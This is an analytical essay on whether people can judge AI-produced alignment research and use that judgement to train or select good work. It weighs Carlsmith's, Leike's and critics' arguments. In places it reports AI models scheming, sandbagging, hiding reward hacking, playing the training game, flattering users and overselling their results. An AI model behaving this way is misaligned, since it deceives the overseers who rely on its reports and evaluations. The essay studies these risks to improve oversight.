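# Can humans recognise good alignment research, and can that judgement draw useful work out of AI systems?

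## The question and the argument it tests

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and on finding out whether they do. "Alignment" refers to what a system is trying to do, not to how clever or moral it is. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, published in Transformer, gives two examples. An aligned system may try to meet a request but be too stupid to succeed, and it may help a ruthless scammer run a huge phishing attack just as he wished. Several AI companies now expect AI systems to take over much of this research. Whether that can work depends on whether humans can tell sound alignment research from work that only looks sound, and on whether developers can use that ability to get good research out of a model.

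Two examples illustrate alignment research. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false. To reduce this, a researcher devises a training method, applies it to a model and measures whether the model becomes less sycophantic, including on tests not used to develop the method. The researcher also checks that the model has not become worse at mathematics or following instructions. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work this way on sycophancy and nine other faults, such as deception. The second example is the search for hidden objectives, which a model may have without revealing them in its ordinary answers. Marks and colleagues (2025) examined whether various auditing techniques could detect them. Joe Carlsmith's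 *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) lists their study as an example of experimental alignment research.

### Why developers want AI systems to do it

People who can do this work are scarce. Transformer reports that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model. By 2025 the number had grown sixfold, but safety was still a small fraction of AI research. Chen and colleagues say human time is the bottleneck even for well-understood faults, because someone has to repeat the slow cycle of proposing a method, running the experiment and checking the fix. They put the cost of one of their AI agents at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid experienced researchers.

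Speed probably matters more than cost. AI systems already help to make AI more capable. If that work accelerates while safety research still depends on slow and scarce human labour, Carlsmith sees "a recipe for disaster", unless the safety problem needs little labour or developers hold back. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives much the same reason, that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear recursive self-improvement, but also reports a hope that it will produce a breakthrough in safety.

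AI companies are planning for research to be automated. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it has a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also do alignment research, though it warns that nobody can assume alignment will keep up. In *AI #193*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's statement that "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" may be imminent, which comes from its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. For now, OpenAI says, people still judge which ideas and results to pursue, and this report is about that judgement.

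### How a judgement trains a model

Developers first train a language model to predict a large amount of text. This gives it a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably make it do what a user asks, so developers commonly train it further with human feedback. People compare several of the model's answers to the same request and mark the better ones. The developers then train a second model on these judgements to score answers that nobody has looked at. A score that a training process gives to what a model does is called a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, each answer receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y on task x, the goal of training is to raise the average of r(x, y) over the answers the model actually gives. Rewards can also come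 from a program that checks whether code runs correctly, or from another AI model that grades answers against a written rubric.

The method works well on tasks that people can judge. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model the company trained this way, to those of an ordinary model 100 times larger. The extra training used about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used in GPT-3's original training. OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that the method is limited because it assumes humans can accurately evaluate what the system does, and that a model might instead learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear.

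For example, a model might write two reports on the same experiment. One is sound but rather dull, and reviewers give it 6 out of 10. The other has a flaw hidden by a confident summary, and they give it 8. Training would then make reports like the second more likely, because it uses only the scores.

Reward is only one of three uses for a judgement:

- **Selection.** The developer has the model produce many pieces of work and keeps those that evaluators rate highest. The model itself does not change.
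- **Imitation.** The developer collects work that evaluators approve of and trains the model to produce more like it.
- **Reward.** The developer scores the model's own attempts and trains it to score higher.

Selection can only pick from what a model already produces, whereas training on a reward can lead the model to new ways of pleasing the evaluator. Jan Leike, who heads alignment research at Anthropic, mentions versions of both methods, and of training on examples, in *Alignment is not solved*, a post of January 2026. If models lack "research taste", the sense of which questions and results are worth pursuing, he writes that developers could write training examples of good taste, or let models try many things and filter the findings. In areas where progress is hard to measure, they could write a rubric, have the automated researchers optimise for it, and refine it until it is hard to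 cheat.

All of this serves elicitation, which means getting a model to do a task as well as it can, through training, selection or prompting. A model may be capable of research that it does not produce. Carlsmith focuses on this gap because he expects that AI systems capable of escaping human control would also be capable of alignment research at the level of the best human experts. On this view, some developer will probably have had a system capable of such research before any such escape. Being able to judge the research helps to close the gap even if nobody trains the model on those judgements, because a developer who can tell whether a change of prompt or tools has improved the research can proceed by trial and error.

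### A minimum viable product for alignment

In business, a minimum viable product is the simplest version of a product that does a useful job. Leike, then at OpenAI, borrowed the term in 2022 to propose that people build an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors, instead of trying to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. He argued that existing methods, such as training on human feedback, might be enough to build such a system if people can recognise a good alignment proposal when they see one, perhaps with help from AI systems they trust.

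OpenAI adopted the idea that year. In a post for the company, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it" and that they expected OpenAI's researchers to spend more and more of their effort reviewing AI systems' work. The systems would need only human-level ability in the relevant fields, and the three thought such systems would be easier to align than ones much smarter than people. They conceded that this might be wrong, and that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous to use.

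A year later the company set up a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years. Leike discussed the plan in episode 24 of AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research. The team has since disbanded, but Leike has kept to the goal. In *Alignment is not solved* he calls the alignment of superhuman systems an unsolved problem and argues that developers can avoid facing it directly if they build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. He argues that they will be able to read and understand its work because alignment research is their own field.

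Carlsmith's restatement sets a higher bar. His "alignment MVP" is AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He compares two routes to a safe superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human): people work out everything alone, or they build an alignment MVP and continue with its help. Building the MVP should be no harder than building the safe superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence unaided could also build the MVP. With the MVP's help, they might reach a safe superintelligence even if they couldn't do so alone. They could still review the MVP's research as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. Carlsmith thinks the plan has "a real shot", but he says it could fail for lack of time, data or effort, because the models scheme against their developers, or because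 nobody can evaluate the research well enough, which is the problem he discusses for most of his essay.

### Judging the work and judging where it came from

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which judges research by examining the research itself, from process-focused evaluation, which judges it by what is known about the person or system that produced it. In his example, a reader wants to know whether a string theory textbook written by some professors is accurate and up to date. The reader can study the book and try to follow its claims, which is output-focused, or ask about the professors' reputation and the book's peer review, which is process-focused.

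In practice people combine checking the work with trusting whoever did it, often without noticing. A manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss a bug that an employee hid on purpose. The review works because the manager also has reason to think the employee is not hiding bugs. Scientists, likewise, can usually assume that a colleague is trying to get things right. Grounds for this trust are harder to find for an AI system. Developers can study how its behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they cannot, or try to read its internal workings, but where the evidence from these methods is weak, they have to examine the work itself more rigorously. So people's success in judging human research does not settle whether they can judge an AI system's.

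### The argument in four premises

The plan that Leike proposed and the companies now pursue rests on an argument with four premises. "Evaluators" here means the person, group or AI-assisted process that judges the research.

1. Evaluators can tell good alignment research from bad.
2. They still can when training or selection has optimised the work to win their approval.
3. Training or selecting on their judgement brings out the good work that a model is capable of.
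4. This holds even for a model that is playing the training game, that is, behaving in training so as to get a high reward, whatever the developers intended.

If all four hold, a developer can use computing power to produce alignment research that people have good reason to trust, without first establishing what the model's goals are. The developer would then not need an aligned model to get help with alignment, which would remove the idea's apparent circularity.

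If premise 1 is false and humans cannot recognise good alignment research, there is no basis for using selection, imitation or reward to get useful work from AI systems. Research by humans would have the same problem, as Leike pointed out in 2022, because nobody could tell which proposals to adopt. OpenAI held that judging alignment research is much easier than doing it. Carlsmith observes that researchers disagree about which existing work is good.

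Evaluators might also judge ordinary papers well but misjudge work that a model has learned to make appealing to them. Premise 1 would then hold, but premise 2 would not. The developer could still use the evaluators' judgement to filter human research, but could not rely on it as a training target, and may become confident in a false result. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that optimisation concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. OpenAI's answer to this problem in 2022 was to train models that help people evaluate.

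If premise 3 fails, reviewers still reject bad work, but they receive little good work, and safety research falls behind. The developer may also mistake mediocre research for the best the model can do. Leike believes developers can compensate for a model's research weaknesses in many ways, while Carlsmith warns that a young field like alignment has few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback.

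If only premise 4 fails, the method works on models that are honestly trying to help, but a developer has to show that its model is one of them before relying on the research. On the hopeful view, a model that seeks a high score will do good research when nothing else scores well. On the opposing view, it will find easier ways to score well, and a scheming model, which covertly pursues its own goal, may deliberately perform below its ability (sandbagging). A scheming model could also distort evidence about its behaviour, so Carlsmith thinks getting research out of schemers would probably require very strong output-focused evaluation.

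The premises could hold for some alignment research and not for the rest. Carlsmith is more hopeful about research that experiments or formal proofs can check than about research that people can only think and argue about. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, likewise expects theoretical alignment work to be harder to automate than experiments, because it offers no verifiable signal of what counts as progress.

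## Kinds of alignment research and how each can be checked

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In the easiest fields, which he calls "number go up" domains, researchers use one precise measure for both training and evaluation. His main example is the loss of a language model that predicts internet text. If the model gave probability p to the word that came next, its loss on that word is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p shrinks. Researchers average this over a large amount of text, and the model with the lower average is the better predictor, so they can compare models without relying on anyone's opinion. Research on making AI more capable has many such measures, and he suspects that this is why people sometimes think of it as uniquely easy.

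Alignment research has some too. Developers can count how often a model is sycophantic or cheats to get a high reward (reward hacking), or how often the reasoning it writes before an answer misrepresents how it got there. Chen and colleagues gave their AI agents a task of this kind, which was to lower the rate of a known fault.

In biology or physics, reviewers can rarely judge a piece of work by a single number. They ask whether the researchers ran the experiment well, what the results mean, whether that interpretation fits other data and what to try next. The answers are vaguer, but Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of answering such questions, since these sciences have made clear progress and their experts agree about much of it. He credits experiments, which keep testing ideas against new data, and formal methods, which let people check mathematics. People have done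 that decently even without software that verifies proofs. Work seems to him harder to judge in fields that lack these, such as neuroscience, where researchers have limited experimental access to the brain, and economics, where they often cannot run controlled experiments.

He counts much of alignment research as ordinary science of this kind and calls it empirical alignment research. Among his examples, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model against the bad intentions it displayed in its written reasoning. This training hid the model's reward hacking but did not remove it. Researchers running such experiments have an advantage over biologists because they can inspect and alter a model's internals and work at the speed of a computer. The advantage might shrink if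 pre-training, the initial text-prediction stage, turned out to produce schemers, because researchers would then have to repeat that expensive stage in many variants to find one that does not.

The remaining kind is conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal methods help much. People reach a view by thinking and arguing, but they never find out whether it was right, or at least not in time. Carlsmith gives philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate as examples. A forecast has a true answer, but people have to act on the forecast before they can learn it.

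Whether work counts as conceptual research depends on the tools available for checking it, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Einstein's work on relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it is not conceptual research in this sense because physicists could evaluate it with mathematics and empirical predictions. The classification can change over time. Early discussions of deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training to hide its real goals, were conceptual research for anyone judging them at the time, but researchers can now test some of the hypotheses on more capable models.

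Conceptual alignment research includes theories of agency, critiques of methods that nobody can test yet, overall strategies, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Carlsmith thinks the human record in such fields looks "pretty weak" because disagreement is widespread and persistent. He notes that philosophers often agree about which work is of top quality even when they disagree about the answers. That agreement matters because drawing expert-level work out of a model only requires evaluators who can recognise work at that level. But he remains pessimistic because philosophers agree only partly about quality.

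How much this matters depends on how much conceptual research the plan needs. Carlsmith assumes that the full path to a safe superintelligence needs a lot of it. He is cautiously optimistic that the nearer goal of an alignment MVP would mainly require much more empirical work of roughly the present kind. A commenter on the essay identified this as an important point of disagreement. Even on Carlsmith's view, someone must still combine the experiments into an accurate estimate of risk, which is partly a conceptual task.

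### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Leike makes a related distinction, which Bowkis and colleagues adopt, between tasks that range from crisp to fuzzy. Anyone can verify success on a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike also mentions deciding which of two answers is less offensive, or whether a person came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. He assumes there that a true answer exists but that the judge usually has access only to proxies for it.

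A research project usually contains both crisp and fuzzy tasks. According to *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic's model Claude now writes almost all of the company's research code and can run standard workflows, such as evaluations, mostly by itself. Leike fears that fuzzy tasks, such as applying research taste, may delay the work.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that tasks which look crisp are full of small judgement calls, so developers can't simply hand those tasks to AI and keep people on the fuzzy ones. For example, an agent that attacks a model to find its faults has to decide which faults to look for, what situation to build, how to read the model's behaviour and how to present the result. A reader made much the same objection in a comment on Leike's post, adding that it would be impractical to double-check judgement that runs through the whole process. Leike replied that most of these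 calls arguably do not matter much, though he also called better performance on fuzzy tasks one of the plan's weakest points, on which there has been little progress. His reply is plausible for the layout of a chart but less convincing for the choice of which faults to look for, so a reviewer has to be able to tell which calls matter.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Hardly anyone could write a rule for which arrangements of pixels show a bus, yet people recognise a bus at a glance and agree about it, so their answers make good training data. Bowkis and colleagues put much everyday writing in the same class, and think models do well at it because people could give them a reliable training signal. They reserve the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

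The word "systematically" is important in that definition. Suppose reviewer i gives a piece of work of true quality q the score q + b + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the reviewer's independent error and b is a bias that all the reviewers share. Averaging over n reviewers divides the typical effect of the independent errors by √n but leaves b unchanged. To use invented numbers, if independent errors are typically 10 points, they will typically shift the average of 100 reviewers' scores by only 1 point. But if all the reviewers overrate confident summaries by 8 points, the average will still be about 8 points too high, and a reward based on it will carry the same error.

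Whether a task is hard to supervise also depends on who supervises it. Some tasks are easy for a specialist to judge but hard for everyone else. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using such tasks to test methods of assisting reviewers, because the specialist can supply the right answer afterwards.

The LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* uses "fuzzy" differently. It calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, so spotting a bus would barely count. Its argument matters here under either definition. People who build benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, leave out tasks that are hard to grade, so developers learn less from a high score about how well a model does the parts of research that are hard to judge.

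Bowkis and colleagues cite the history of science as evidence that research contains hard-to-supervise tasks. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, without good evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Carlsmith cites this breakthrough as easy to evaluate, but it also ended a long period of bad judgement. Both readings are fair, because physicists judged poorly while they relied on what seemed plausible, and experiments eventually corrected them.

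That correction took decades, and physicists could be wrong in the meantime without serious consequences. Alignment researchers may not have time to correct their mistakes, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. Carlsmith makes the same comparison with capabilities research, where a team can try again after a failed training run.

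### Three cases

How much an evaluator can test depends heavily on what the research claims. The three examples below are invented, including their numbers.

**A lower jailbreak score.** A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose an AI agent proposes a new training method and reports that it cuts successful jailbreaks from 40 in 100 attempts to 5 in 100. This is "number go up" work. An evaluator can rerun the test, try prompts that the agent never saw, and check that the model has not simply started to refuse harmless requests as well. Someone has to decide whether each answer counts as harmful, which is a fuzzy task, but for most answers it is about as hard as spotting a bus. (Instructions for making a dangerous chemical may need a chemist.)

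If the agent claims only that its method lowers this score, the evaluator needs little judgement to check it. But if it claims that the model is now safe from misuse, she has to judge whether the test prompts resemble future attacks, and whether the method has made the model safer or only better at this test. Bowkis and colleagues expect humans to keep making judgements like these in the early stages of automation.

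**A probe that detects lying.** A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The simplest kind takes a list of numbers h from inside the model and computes the score w·h + b, with w and b chosen so that lies score high and honest answers score low. Suppose an agent collects examples by telling a model to play a con man in half of the conversations and a helpful assistant in the rest, and the probe is right on 96% of the conversations the agent set aside for testing.

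The evaluator can repeat the experiment, and she will probably get about 96% again. But the probe may have learned to recognise the con man rather than the lie. She can test this by having the con man say true things and the assistant say false ones. If accuracy then drops to about 4%, the probe is still labelling the con man a liar and the assistant honest, so it has learned the roles. These are ordinary scientific tests, and they work well once somebody has thought of them. She would most like to have a collection of lies that a capable model told for its own reasons, but to build one she would first need another way of catching such lies. Without it, she has to judge for herself whether the probe would work on them.

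She also has to check that the agent doesn't overstate its result, since it could easily write "detects lying" where it should write "separates these two sets of conversations". Ryan Greenblatt writes in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) that, in his experience, AI systems often oversell their work and downplay problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

**An argument that a future system will not scheme.** Suppose an agent argues that the next model will not scheme because its training rewards only short tasks and so gives it no reason to form long-term goals. The evaluator can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether the cited studies found what the agent says they found. She can also apply the same training to a smaller model and look for signs of long-term goals. These checks do not test the claim itself, because it concerns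 a more capable system that may be able to recognise a test. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers cannot safely put such a system where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how relevant each one is. So this is conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, even though it draws on experiments.

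It is clearly a fuzzy task, since experts disagree about it. Showing that it is hard to supervise is harder, because that would mean showing that human judgement errs systematically on this question, and nobody can measure the error without knowing the answer. The evidence has to come from other questions where the truth came out later, such as whether the aether exists, and a reader may doubt how well that evidence carries over. This doubt does not make the argument any safer to rely on, because the evaluator still has no measured error rate.

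### Conceptual judgement inside ordinary science

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay raised a problem similar to the con man problem, arguing that the essay misses how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. The commenter wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others, using different methods, about 10. As far as the commenter could tell, the lower figure came from measuring how quickly the chemical disappears from the gap between two cells and assuming that most of it is reabsorbed. The commenter thinks most of it diffuses out of the gap instead. If so, the 1-millisecond experiments were accurate but measured diffusion rather than reabsorption.

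The commenter then imagines a scientist called Emma who distrusts conceptual work and believes only what she can test. Emma repeats both experiments and gets the same two numbers. She tries other methods, most of which agree on 10 milliseconds, and concludes that biology is messy and that measurements depend on context. She never considers that one of the experiments did not measure what it was meant to measure. The commenter expects that some of Carlsmith's examples of empirical alignment research have this fault, but does not know which.

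Carlsmith agreed in his reply that ordinary science takes a great deal of conceptual thinking, but repeated that his category depends on the tools available for evaluation. Suspecting that the chemical leaves the gap before the cells reabsorb it takes conceptual thinking. But if an AI system suggested this, biologists could plausibly test it, for instance by blocking reabsorption with a drug and seeing whether the gap clears more slowly. Carlsmith granted that people would still have to interpret the result and notice which measurement comes closer to what they want to know, but they would have many experiments to help them.

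The commenter accepted the definition but objected that when a model says a paper looks good, a researcher cannot confirm that no key idea is missing. If the model names a missing idea, the researcher can usually check it. The commenter already has this problem with sycophantic models that fail to mention a confusion in the work they are shown. Carlsmith replied that, as long as the model is not deliberately holding ideas back, asking it for a missing idea is much like asking it for a new design that makes training more efficient. Companies badly want models to be good at that, so they have a commercial reason to solve the problem. The commenter roughly agreed about the incentive but doubted that current training methods can solve the problem.

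Carlsmith's reply works for objections that somebody has raised. It gives less support to premise 1, that evaluators can tell good alignment research from bad, because an evaluator may accept a flawed paper if nobody thinks of the right objection. In the invented probe case, a reviewer who never wondered about the con man would see the 96% result replicated and approve the work. Empirical alignment research is easier to check than conceptual research, but a successful replication is weak evidence that the experiment measured the right thing.

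Another commenter called Carlsmith's three kinds "an unnecessary distraction" and said that the only thing that matters is how hard progress is to verify. On this commenter's account, people judge ideas either by new outside evidence or by their own sense of what is plausible, elegant and consistent with what they already know, and they differ enormously in how good that sense is. In a field like biology, people with good judgement work out the answer from hints, then gather evidence until everyone else has to accept it, as happened with plate tectonics in geology. Philosophers have no such evidence to gather, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise in the profession and hire others like themselves.

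Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what matters. He kept his categories because he wants to know what makes some work easier to verify, and he thinks experiments and formal methods are among the most important factors. That seems a good enough reason, since a developer has to predict whether people will be able to check a piece of research before handing it to an AI system. But the commenter's account adds that the result also depends on who judges the work, which the three categories leave out. Where outside evidence is scarce, some people may still judge well, but an institution will have trouble identifying them.

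## Is judging research easier than producing it?

The case for premise 1 usually starts from the general principle that judging work takes less effort than producing it. Leike calls this "evaluation is easier than generation" in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) and says it holds in most areas of life. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well. People choose sensibly between smartphones they could not build. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four three-hour reviews take 12 hours in total.

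Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, makes the same comparison in *Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He needs months or years to write a paper but can tell in a couple of hours whether someone else's is any good, though catching fraud might take longer. He also imagines an AI system that writes a million lines of code. If an AI assistant flags line 394,894 as suspicious, a programmer can check that line far more easily than she could have found the bug alone. Leike uses a similar example in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023).

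Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training on human feedback, defended the principle that research is easier to judge than to produce in the online discussion of Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). He saw "massive gaps between recognition and generation" in mathematics, and also in physics and computer science, even where nobody has stated a formal theorem. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that judging is easy in those fields because they already have robust mathematical formulations of what they study, and alignment has none. Christiano answered that a good formulation is much easier to recognise than to invent. He placed alignment somewhere between those three fields and ones where everything rests on complicated judgements.

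### What the comparison with checking a proof supports

A sudoku takes a long time to solve, as Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two. Computer scientists make this idea precise by calling a yes-or-no problem "in P" if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is "in NP" if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check that quickly. For example, one problem in NP is whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, more than 10³⁰, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it.

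Leike cites this as the formal case for his principle. It supports the claim that finding an answer can be enormously harder than checking one. But computer scientists define NP to include only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so the comparison cannot show which research questions are like that. For some other problems, checking is harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, for example, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it will. A defender of the principle can reply that a customer need not judge every possible program, since she can reject any that she can't follow. This seems right, although she will then reject some programs that work.

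Wentworth argues in the comments on his post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that most real problems lie outside NP. He cannot write down a test that a fridge passes only if it is the best one for him by his own long-term values, and he cannot reliably tell from a biology paper alone whether its result is basically correct. Another commenter refined the point, saying that choosing a fridge isn't a problem in the computer scientist's sense because nobody can describe even a very slow computation that would settle it. Working out whether a future model will scheme looks much more like choosing a fridge than solving a sudoku.

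Formal proof can still help with part of the work. Leike suggests having an AI system prove theorems and an ordinary program check the proofs line by line, so that nobody has to trust the system. But the program only checks that the theorem follows from its assumptions. If an AI system gave Wentworth a proof that a certain fridge was best for him, he could not tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about his values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, makes the same objection to proofs of alignment. He thinks that people who could state the right theorem would already have done nearly all the work, and that if the AI system states it for them, they have to trust its informal explanation of what the theorem means.

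### A weak claim and a strong one

The principle that judging is easier than producing is a weak claim, because it compares only the effort each takes. The plan to automate alignment research needs something closer to a strong claim, that evaluators accept almost no bad work. Neither claim follows from the other. For example, a reviewer who approves every paper after reading only its title spends little effort on judging but accepts all the bad work.

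One critic of Aschenbrenner's estimate of a couple of hours replied that psychologists built on unsound papers for years before many of the results failed to replicate, and that an alignment paper's quality depends on whether its ideas prove useful later. The critic accepted that judging alignment research is probably somewhat easier than doing it, but doubted that the advantage is large enough to make much difference to automation. Aschenbrenner also expects the advantage to help developers only up to a point. He notes that GPT-3 could not reliably have caught a nefarious GPT-4, even though judging is easier than producing.

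In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike described a strong version of the claim, that people can tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. If that were true, he wrote, training on human feedback should in principle be enough to build the first automated alignment researcher. He thought it unlikely, though he did not rule it out for the first systems able to do useful work. He was optimistic about an intermediate claim, that people with AI assistance are better at judging proposals than at writing them.

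Leike also considers precision much more important here than recall. Precision is the share of accepted work that is good, and recall is the share of good work that evaluators accept. He reasons that if evaluators reject a good proposal, the developer can use more computing power to have the model write others, but writing more does not remove a bad proposal that they have already accepted.

### How much of the accepted work is good

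Suppose a share g of all proposals is good, evaluators accept a share a of the good ones, and their false acceptance rate, the share of bad ones they accept, is f. The share of accepted work that is good is then

ga / (ga + (1 − g)f).

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposals are good, and that evaluators accept 80 of the good ones and 20% of the 900 bad ones, which is 180. They judge four proposals in five correctly, but only about 31% of the 260 they accept are good. If they accepted only 1% of the bad proposals, which is 9, and still accepted 80 good ones, about 90% of the accepted proposals would be good.

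The result depends just as much on the share of proposals that are good. In the table, evaluators are still assumed to accept 80% of good work.

| Share of proposals that are good | Accepted work that is good, if evaluators accept 20% of bad work | Accepted work that is good, if evaluators accept 1% of bad work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 10% | 31% | 90% |
| 1% | 4% | 45% |

Leike's point about recall follows from the same formula. If stricter evaluators accept only 40% of good work and 0.5% of bad work, about 90% of what they accept is still good. They find half as many good proposals, so the developer has the model write 2,000 instead of 1,000 to get 80 good ones again. Having the model write more does not raise the share of good work accepted by evaluators who accept 20% of bad work. From 10,000 proposals they would accept 800 good ones and 1,800 bad ones, so still only 31% of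 the accepted proposals would be good.

A second review can help filter out bad proposals. If 10% of proposals are good, and two evaluators each accept 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, then both will accept 64% of the good proposals and 4% of the bad ones, provided their errors are independent. About 64% of the proposals that pass both reviews will be good. This gain shrinks or disappears if the evaluators share a bias.

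Whether 31% is acceptable depends on what the developer does with the work. It may be good enough for a list of ideas to test, because follow-up experiments will eliminate many of the bad ones, and a developer with many AI agents can pursue many ideas at once. It would be far too low for arguments that a new model is safe to deploy. To be 99% sure that an accepted proposal is good when only 10% of proposals are, the developer would have to accept fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the bad ones.

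Wentworth argued in the 2022 discussion that the starting share of good work is tiny. He reasoned that, of all possible ten-page documents that a human evaluator would take for a good alignment proposal, nearly all are bad, because being good as well is a further, complicated requirement that shrinks the set exponentially. Another commenter gave made-up figures in which 2²⁰⁰ possible texts look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct.

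Christiano replied that the argument would apply equally to proposals by people, however clever they were, and would imply that almost everything people write to look like good alignment work is persuasive but bad. He thought that was only partly true. In the formula, g is the share of good work among the proposals that somebody actually writes. Counting possible documents reveals little about g, because an honest researcher does not pick at random from everything that looks promising. For an AI system, g depends on how the developer trained it, and training it to please evaluators can also raise their false acceptance rate.

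### Doubts about verification

One commenter in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* expected that people would adopt bad proposals too readily. Informal arguments often look good despite hidden flaws, and the commenter pointed to the history of philosophy and cryptography. Formalising an argument helps less than one might hope, because someone still has to argue informally that the formal concepts match the ones people care about. Even if people learn to distrust their first impressions and keep searching for flaws, they need to know when they have searched enough to run the system.

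Christiano had no doubt that it is easier to recognise a good cipher than to design one, and easier to recognise an attack on a cipher than to invent one, even though cryptographers often make mistakes. The commenter replied with the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard that nobody can yet prove is secure. For people who already had the background knowledge, designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that humanity had spent learning what a good cipher has to withstand.

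The two seem to be counting different kinds of effort. A cryptographer who knows the standard attacks can test a new cipher fairly easily, but the field first had to discover those attacks, which was much harder. Alignment researchers are still working out what to test for, and until they have done so, the ease of each review is little reassurance. This is also a reason for people to keep doing alignment research themselves. Christiano himself made this argument in the same discussion, saying that people who are good at the work are more likely to know what to look for when an AI system does it.

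In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth gives almost no credence to Christiano's view that checking solutions is generally easy. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random thing in his house, such as his keyboard or fridge, he would usually find a flaw that he had never noticed, that makes his life worse, and that he would gladly have paid to fix. Companies have no reason to fix these flaws because buyers don't know what to pay attention to. He expects alignment work delegated to AI to turn out bad in the same way, because people don't understand well enough what they want, but he still thinks delegating most alignment work has a significant chance of succeeding.

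A commenter on the post had the opposite experience. When he learned more about popular products, he mostly found clever ideas behind them. He added that a buyer only needs things that improve her life, even if a much longer investigation would have turned up something better. Wentworth's fridge is surely better than any he could build, which is all that the weak claim requires. But his example is evidence against the strong claim, because he accepted a product with a flaw that he did not look for. Overlooking a flaw in a method for aligning a very capable system could be a disaster rather than a nuisance.

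Yudkowsky's doubt is mainly about this difference in the consequences of a mistake. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he says people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, as scientists usually do. He thinks the lethal part is having to get it right on "the first critical try". He accepts that checking is easier than producing in most fields, but he attributes this to people being able to test an answer or understanding what makes one good. A system too weak to kill anyone may not behave like one that could, and developers cannot check an AI system's assurance that a safe small-scale test resembles the real case. He has also watched other people fall for arguments that would not fool him, and concludes that he probably has the same weakness without noticing it.

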